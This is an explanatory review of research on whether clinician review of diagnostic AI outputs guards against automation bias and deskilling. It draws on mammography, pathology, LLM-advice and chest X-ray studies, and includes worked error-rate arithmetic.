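# Does keeping a clinician in the loop protect against dependence on diagnostic AI?

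## What is a clinician in the loop meant to prevent?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a medical image, a recording or a patient's record and returns a finding, a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Most of it is sold on the understanding that a clinician will review each output and decide whether to act on it. This arrangement is called human in the loop or, in medicine, clinician in the loop. It is meant to keep the software's mistakes from reaching patients. The worry is that clinicians may become dependent on the software, relying on it so much that they miss its errors or diagnose less well without it.

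*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. A pathologist examines a marrow smear and estimates the share of plasma cells, because the diagnosis requires at least 10% of a certain kind. Software can now classify the cells. In the example, it gives a borderline cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor of another cell type. By convention, the software displays only the more likely label, so the pathologist sees "plasma cell" but not how close the probabilities were. If enough such labels are wrong and the pathologist does not correct them, a patient may start a demanding course of chemotherapy for a disease they do not have. The pathologist can prevent this by looking at the cells and correcting the count.

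Keeping a clinician in the loop is meant to make diagnosis safer on the assumption that the AI will sometimes be wrong and the clinician will notice. Few people dispute that the AI will make mistakes. The protection depends on the clinician noticing them, and both the World Health Organization's ethics principles and a European Union law, the AI Act, rely on this when they call for human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which uses medical diagnostics as one of its examples, points out the irony that developers often build AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts, and the same experts then end up checking it. However, a reviewer who is worse than the AI on average can still be useful if they are right in some of the cases where the AI is wrong and can tell which cases those are.

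### Review before the action, after it, or not at all

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that differ in when staff review the AI's work. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews the output before anything happens. For example, a clinician reads an alert that a patient may be deteriorating, then decides whether to order tests. With a human on the loop, the software starts the action itself, such as contacting a patient, and staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards. In automated use, the software performs the task at scale and passes staff only the cases that meet agreed criteria for escalation. Hospitals can also run a tool silently, logging its outputs without showing them to anyone, to learn how it performs on local patients before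 it can influence their care.

A clinician in the loop can stop an error before it affects the patient, whereas a reviewer on the loop can only correct it afterwards, if it is found while a correction still helps. Autonomous diagnosis has neither safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial of autonomous software for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in 900 people with diabetes. The software correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not, and no specialist read the images at the point of care. The makers of such software have to show that it is accurate enough by itself. With a clinician in the loop, part of that burden of proof moves to the clinician, whose ability to catch errors is seldom examined as closely.

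Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, draw the boundary where the clinician stops authorizing each case. Their scale runs from information (A0) and advice (A1) through actions that the software prepares and a human confirms (A2) to actions that it carries out within set bounds (A3) and management that adapts as it goes (A4). They classify tasks within a workflow, not products, so the same software could be at A1 in one clinic and at A3 in another. The boundary falls between A2 and A3, and a clinician in the loop belongs to A1 and A2. The clinician has to write the order at A1 but only has to release a prepared one at A2, which is why Liu and Liu insist that the authorization be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

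### Where the AI comes in a reading

Even when a clinician reviews every AI output, the timing of the review affects what they can catch. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes AI as a concurrent reader when the radiologist sees its results while interpreting the images, and as a second reader when the radiologist reads the scan first and then turns on the AI. Several studies cited in the guide found that concurrent reading takes less time, with minimally poorer performance.

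AI can also sort the cases before a human looks. *Low-dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* describes using AI as the first reader, so that the radiologist examines only the nodules that it has classed as significant. This saves the most work but requires the most accuracy, because a radiologist may never see a nodule that the AI does not class as significant. Breast screening programmes have a milder version, in which the AI's score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, researchers modelled one such scheme and compared it with routine reading by two radiologists. It would have cut the reading workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading found. When they instead added the AI as an extra read, the programme found more cancers, but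 workload rose by 6% and recalls of women for further tests rose by 11.3%.

These schemes give a clinician unequal chances to correct the AI. When the AI is a second reader, the radiologist forms a first opinion without it, but its output can still lead the radiologist to abandon that opinion. A concurrent reader can draw the radiologist's attention from the start towards the marks on the image and away from the rest. When the AI sorts patients, its worst mistake is to put a sick patient in the low-risk group, which the programme gives the least human attention. Results from one scheme are therefore weak evidence about another, so *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, pools its studies separately for triage, for AI that replaces one of the two human readers and for marks that appear during a single reading.

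### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

A clinician reviewing AI advice can rely on it too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance then means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Reliance is different from trust, because a clinician may report little trust in a tool and follow it anyway. Researchers therefore have to look at decisions as well as questionnaires.

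Over-reliance can take the form of an error of commission, in which a clinician acts on a wrong output, or an error of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem that the AI did not flag. Sánchez reviews a mammography experiment on each. In one, radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion while seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI and that was sometimes wrong. In the other, readers looked for cancers in images where the AI had not marked the tumour. Errors of commission also affect patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs.

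Some researchers use a narrower definition of over-reliance, which takes account of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which a person over-relies only if they start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. Keeping the right answer counts as correct self-reliance. When the person starts wrong and the AI is right, switching counts as correct reliance on the AI, and refusing to switch counts as incorrect self-reliance. The narrower definition avoids blaming the AI for a tumour that the radiologist would have missed anyway. It works only if the clinician's first opinion is on record, so researchers can't use it for concurrent reading, where the clinician sees the AI's output from the start. They have to compare readers who have the AI with readers who do not.

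Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. The term came from aviation. Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues used it at NASA's Ames Research Center in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), although Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, credits a 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues with introducing it. The 1996 paper describes people who use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information and thinking it through, and it names medical diagnostics among the fields where automation was spreading. A related term, complacency, means poor monitoring of automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to situations where several tasks compete for a person's attention.

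An automated aid can improve overall performance while creating a new class of errors that a comparison of totals will not reveal. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the other instruments never would. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six further occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still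 did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it.

Research on clinical decision support, the older family of programs that interpret tests or comment on prescriptions, found the same mixture. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, of which 26 came from aviation and 30 from health care. They pooled four of the health care studies, three on electrocardiograms and one on orders for drug infusions, and found that clinicians who saw wrong computer output made wrong decisions 1.26 times as often as clinicians who worked without it (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). In four other studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the system in 6% to 11% of cases. These figures describe software of the 1990s and 2000s and cannot replace measurements of current tools, but they show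 that the effect in medicine is older than modern AI.

### Errors today and skill over time

A clinician can accept a wrong output from an AI tool the first time they use it. Dependence can also build up slowly, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates three ways this may happen. Deskilling is losing an ability the clinician already had. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because the AI does the work through which a trainee would have learned it. Mis-skilling is learning something false from the AI's errors.

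Accepting the AI's errors and losing skill are two parts of dependence that require different tests. Researchers can test whether clinicians accept errors by observing them when the AI is wrong. Testing for lost skill requires measuring how clinicians perform with the AI switched off and comparing that with their performance before they began using it. An endoscopist might do well on the first test by rejecting every false mark on the screen, but do badly on the second by finding fewer growths without the AI than before they started using it.

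Over a longer period, though, the two parts may become linked. Gitau describes how this could happen in the marrow laboratory. Laboratories automate the count because specialists are scarce, and the software then handles the routine cells. The pathologist sees less of the full range of cells, though practice on that range is how pathologists learned to spot wrong labels. This is a proposed mechanism, and the evidence on whether clinicians do lose skill is a separate matter. If the mechanism operates, a clinician can formally stay in the loop while losing the ability that justified the arrangement.

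### When does review lower the error rate?

For a case with exactly one right answer, such as whether a bone has a fracture, simple arithmetic settles what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician rejects and replaces with the right answer. Let *o* be the false override rate, the share of right AI outputs that the clinician replaces with a wrong answer. After review, two groups of errors remain. The AI made some of them and the clinician let them through, which gives *e*(1 − *c*). The clinician introduced the others, which gives (1 − *e*)*o*. Hence:

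final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The AI alone has an error rate of *e*. Review improves on it only if the clinician removes more errors than he or she adds:

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *o*

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from a study. They are calculated for 1,000 hypothetical cases and a clinician who wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's correct outputs.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | AI errors caught | AI errors left | Errors the clinician adds | Final error rate |
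|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40 | 60 | 27 | 8.7% |
| 4% | 40% | 16 | 24 | 29 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 80 | 27 | 10.7% |

In the top row, review lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. In the middle row, the same clinician, reviewing no less carefully, raises it from 4% to 5.3%, because the AI makes fewer errors to catch and gives more right answers that the clinician can wrongly override. At these rates of catching and overriding, review does harm when the AI's error rate is below about 7%. To improve on the better AI, this clinician would have to catch more than 72% of its errors or wrongly override less than 1.7% of its right answers.

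Clinicians who review computer advice can be less accurate than the advice itself. In one experiment, Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 written prescribing cases each, with computer advice that she had made correct in 70% of them. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it, but they would have scored 70% by copying the advice every time. They must have ended with a wrong answer in at least a sixth of the cases where the advice was right, and the more bad advice they caught, the higher that share must have been. The sample was small and the task was prescribing, not diagnosis, but the result shows why a gain over unaided clinicians doesn't prove that their review adds anything to the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI, up to the point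 where the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a reviewer who raises the total number of errors may still do good by catching the most serious ones. The formula also needs a correct answer to judge errors against. Experts may not agree on one for the borderline marrow cell, and an open-ended diagnosis with a treatment plan is rarely just right or wrong.

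The harder problem is that hospitals do not know *c* and *o* for their own staff. Records of daily use show how often clinicians agree with the AI, but Poursoltan and colleagues note that high agreement may mean either that the tool is good or that clinicians have stopped checking it. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In one study they cite, in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers were human errors. Measuring the two rates requires a correct answer established independently of both the clinician and the AI. Researchers have one when they plant wrong AI outputs in written cases (vignette studies) or in stored images with known diagnoses (reader studies), which poses no risk to patients. Trials with patients measure effects on care, but AI errors are rarer in them, and some are discovered only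 months later.

A clinician's *c* and *o* can also change. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, making people less able to detect the remaining failures. Better software would then lower both *e* and *c*, and each change would reduce the benefit of review. Loss of skill would also lower *c*. The table's bottom row has the same AI as the top row, but the clinician catches half as many of its errors, and review leaves patients worse off than the AI alone. This happens once the catch rate falls below about 27%, before it has halved. The hospital's procedures would look the same, because the clinician would still review every case.

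## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment on errors of commission mentioned earlier. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the scale of suspicion, while seeing a suggested category for each. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had simulated. As Sánchez recounts, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

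| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Every group also misrated some mammograms that the AI had rated correctly. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, these figures imply final error rates of about 29% for the very experienced radiologists and 38% for the inexperienced, compared with 30% for a reader who copied every suggestion.

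These catch rates may not carry over to a screening clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than radiologists see in practice, and that the readings had no consequences. The right and wrong suggestions also appeared on different mammograms, so part of the gap may come from how hard those 12 were to rate. Still, a drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is too large for a few difficult images to explain.

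### When the AI marks nothing

In Dratsch's study, the radiologists always had an AI suggestion to disagree with. But when an AI that marks suspicious areas on an image leaves a cancer unmarked, nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on this kind of error by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her team, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten breast-screening readers first read the mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them with a commercial tool that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100, while cameras tracked their eyes. Of the 60 cases in the final set, the AI had correctly marked 26 and correctly left six unmarked. It had missed a cancer in 14 and marked a normal mammogram in the other 14.

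On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Roughly speaking, with AI the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they could find unaided. These are errors of omission, and the readers' unaided results on the same images provide a baseline that Dratsch's figures lack. The unaided round always came first, but any memory of the images would have helped readers in the second round, when they did worse.

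False marks did no such damage. Readers correctly left alone 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked when they had its help, compared with 21% without it. A low score next to a suspicious area may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%, six of the ten readers called for further tests without AI, but only two did with it. Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite category, which did not indicate that the suggestion might be weak.

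The eye-tracking data give only limited evidence about why readers missed the unmarked cancers. With AI, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on those cases, down from 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds on average, down from 0.56. Differences this small make it doubtful that readers simply failed to look. Some may have looked at the tumour and decided that an unmarked area was probably harmless. But these figures are averages over whole cases, so they could be this similar even if nobody looked at the tumour itself.

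Chen's team suggest that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. However, marking more areas to miss fewer cancers also slows readers down. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The study is small and artificial, with ten readers and an AI that missed 14 of 40 cancers, and Sánchez treats its result as a signal rather than an established effect. Still, it is the most direct recent evidence on errors of omission, and it is consistent with Skitka's early experiment, in which students missed events that their automated aid did not announce.

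### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A physician can easily compare a mark or a category with the image. A large language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, with reasons, and the physician has to think through the case to judge it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a randomized trial testing whether physicians spot errors in such advice. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

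The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used the advice.

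Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, and recorded whether the top diagnosis in each answer was correct.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
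| Correct top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The raw differences, 11.6 and 14.4 points, are smaller than the adjusted ones. Both outcomes are averaged over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three, so the harm in those three must have been greater than the averages. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases based on the raw figures, or about 54% based on the adjusted difference.

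That is a rough estimate of the catch rate, and it could be too low or too high. Physicians who noticed an error may have begun to distrust the good advice as well. If so, some of the accuracy was lost on the unaltered cases, and the catch rate was higher than estimated. But physicians who never consulted the model had no wrong advice to catch, so the rate among those who did was probably lower.

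GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but this matters less here than in a test of the model's own accuracy, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The error rate is a bigger difference from practice. A physician who encounters a serious error in every second case has many more chances to become suspicious than one who encounters one a month, but also more chances to be misled. The drop in the average score is therefore a poor guide to the total harm a tool would do in a clinic.

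The trial also does not compare AI with no AI. Physicians in the control group had error-free advice, which probably raised their scores, and physicians without AI might have scored above 84.9%, below 73.3% or anywhere between. The trial shows how much planted errors lower the scores of physicians who have AI advice available. Researchers need a group that works without the advice to find out whether having it is worthwhile overall. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate randomized trial with 60 physicians, addresses that question.

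Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial could not test this because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course. The trial does show that physicians remained vulnerable to the model's errors after 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate its output. Other remedies have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the same group, an accuracy cue raised scores by 7.6 points. In a study by Jabbour's team, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, explanations of biased predictions raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%.

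### Would bad advice from a person do the same harm?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information harms reasoning whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter or from a senior colleague may also mislead a physician, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that the AI source itself had an effect, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group that received the same errors attributed to a human.

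Another experiment, described by Sánchez, made that comparison, and its result supports the objection. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Sánchez takes this to mean that over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice under uncertainty, rather than anything specific to AI.

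The objection is a good argument against the label "automation bias", but a much weaker argument for relying on a clinician in the loop. If physicians miss wrong output for the same reasons that they miss a colleague's mistake, the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching physicians about the particular weaknesses of language models will do little if the underlying problem is that any confident suggestion makes it harder to think of alternatives.

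The objection also affects what the AI should be compared with. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a HealthManagement summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, argues for testing whether clinician and AI together do better than human reasoning alone. By that standard, a tool could mislead physicians in some cases and still be worth having if it helps them in enough others. The test is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but it doesn't measure how many of the tool's errors physicians will stop, which the hospital needs to know if it relies on its physicians as a safeguard.

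### How AI advice shifts a first judgment

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI advice makes clinicians give up a right answer. The participants were 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They first looked at 20 images of stained tissue without AI and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells may miss a mutation. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

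The errors came from a working AI system. Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and then also used it on images from other sources, including images of bowel cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without time pressure, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. Under time pressure, the error fell from 15.3 points to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as a clear error if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the threshold for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. In 29 of these the expert corrected an error, but in the other 38 the expert gave up a correct judgment for the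 AI's incorrect one.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 reversals by all 560 aided estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all estimates, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts accept the AI's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, for example, the experts would have seen 140 wrong outputs, and the 38 reversals would be 27% of them. The 7% also leaves out cases in which both the expert's first estimate and the AI's were wrong. And since there was no second round without AI, some of the reversals may just be experts giving a slightly different estimate two weeks later for an image near the threshold.

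The study is more informative about how the experts combined the AI's estimate with their own. Psychologists describe this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI displays 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to all 560 estimates and found a weight of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate. They call the pull towards the AI's figure anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen.

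According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, splitting the difference, or giving advice a weight of about 0.5, is rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People usually give advice less weight than that, about 0.3. But the pathologist in the example has crossed the 25% threshold. If the true figure was 20%, a compromise that would be sensible on average has turned a right classification into a wrong one. The experts did give poor advice less weight than good advice, but the poor advice still pulled their estimates towards it, so they were only partly able to tell the two apart.

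There were 19 reversals with time pressure and 19 without it. But the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth against 19.4, and the weight given to the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. With so few reversals, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in their number. A ten-second countdown is also an odd way to simulate the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

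More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, or about 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also tended to rely on it less. But the more confident experts felt with the AI on the screen, the more closely they had followed it. A clinician's confidence after consulting the AI is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it.

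Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the study is weak evidence about beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment using text descriptions of breast images, compared 20 residents at two stages of training. The more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of the less advanced ones. The sample is very small, but the direction of the effect matches Rosbach's and Dratsch's results. Still, these studies don't justify assuming that a senior reviewer will catch most errors, since the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study missed more than half.

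### Learning from patients' outcomes

A clinician who accepts a wrong output may later discover the error and then trust the tool less. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether this happens in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. The physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or lowly sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

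In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as having high sensitivity but to only 56% of those labelled as having low sensitivity, so they withheld a useful treatment from almost half of the second group. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving average ratings of 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

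In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The physicians learned so little from the outcomes partly because of whom they chose to treat. Judging whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. The ratings for the highly sensitive patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. This suggests that many physicians noticed how often treated patients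 recovered but did not subtract how often untreated patients did. Because the AI's label influenced whom they treated, it also affected the evidence they could have used to check it.

Even so, the physicians had evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients labelled high-sensitivity and 17 labelled low-sensitivity, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or had a more positive attitude to AI, did not follow the labels more closely than the others.

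Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and had no reason to think that the AI was experimental. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. These reasons justify following the labels at the start more than they justify the effectiveness ratings at the end, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. A more serious limit is that no group in the experiments received labels from a human source. In an earlier version of the task, members of the public showed the same pattern with labels that the researchers did not present as coming from an AI. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point that bad information misleads people wherever it comes from.

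Feedback in medicine is usually worse than in these experiments. A radiologist who accepts a false negative may hear about the cancer a year later, or never. If physicians struggle to correct a classification even when they see each outcome seconds after deciding, hospitals should not expect clinicians to learn when a tool is wrong just by using it.

### What catch rates do these experiments imply?

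| Experiment | What the AI got wrong | Catch rate | Correct on the same cases without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category on a mammogram | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | Not known |
| Yan Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | Cancer left unmarked | 39% (median) | 71% |
| Yan Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | Normal mammogram marked | 39% | 21% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors planted in written advice | Roughly 54% to 62%, by inference | Not known |
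| Rosbach and colleagues | Wrong side of the 25% threshold | Cannot be computed | Not given for these cases |

The catch rates range from about one in five errors to about three in five. Rosbach's result cannot be placed in that range without knowing how many AI estimates fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Vinas's experiments do not give a catch rate, because the physicians chose treatments and a label about drug sensitivity is not a diagnosis they could correct.

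The range is not a ranking of tools or specialties, because the experiments differ in how hard the cases were, how often the AI erred and what counts as a correct answer. A low catch rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the AI misled clinicians, since they might have got the same cases wrong without it. Chen's readers caught 39% of each kind of error, which was much worse than they did alone for unmarked cancers but better than they did alone for false marks.

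Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on where a tool falls in this range. In the earlier illustration, a clinician wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's correct outputs. If that clinician catches 60% of the AI's errors, review reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 5% of cases. With a catch rate of 20%, that threshold rises to 13%.

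## Do clinicians reject good AI advice, and would the AI do better alone?

A clinician can also misuse a diagnostic tool by overruling it when it is right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans in routine work while a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. The share of flags they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

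Rejecting a flag is under-reliance only if the patient had a clot, and rates of agreement don't show whether the patient did. The early rejections may have been sound responses to false alarms. Radiologists may have later rejected fewer flags because they had good reason to trust the software or because they checked less. But some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them. If they saw similar patients, they cannot all have been using the software well. Finding out which of them were right requires independent confirmation of which patients had clots.

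### How an ideal reasoner would use the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions and some with both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each finding instead of a mark or a category. The radiologists gave their own probabilities with a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

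To determine the correct answers, Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to read the same X-rays with the clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the radiologists' probability estimates averaged above 50%. Their main results cover two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lung (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

The AI's predictions were closer to this reference than those of 78% of the radiologists, but the radiologists were on average no more accurate with the AI than without it. They did take its predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when they could see them. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the reference.

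To explain why good advice didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, who revises a probability by Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The model is:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without the AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give both terms full weight, so *b* and *d* would both be 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

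Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an output that is four times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent, based on something the radiologist had not noticed. An ideal reasoner would multiply the odds by four and arrive at 50%. A radiologist who uses the estimated weights would arrive at about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's output automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

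Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some judgments worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right probability. In the model, radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose, for example, that 15% of patients have an opacity, and a radiologist notices a shadow on one patient's X-ray. The AI usually displays 60% for X-rays with such a shadow, but for this one it displays 30%. That is surprisingly low, so it should make the radiologist less suspicious. A radiologist who forgets that the AI has examined the same shadow compares the 30% with the usual 15% and becomes more suspicious instead. In the experiment, when the AI displayed a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' own probabilities rose on average, while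 the ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the radiologists' assessments by the effect that ignoring this overlap should have.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, no further than the ideal reasoner | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
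| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is how an AI better than most radiologists could leave the average unchanged. The AI helped most when it was confident that a finding was absent. It did harm when it was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident without it that the finding was absent.

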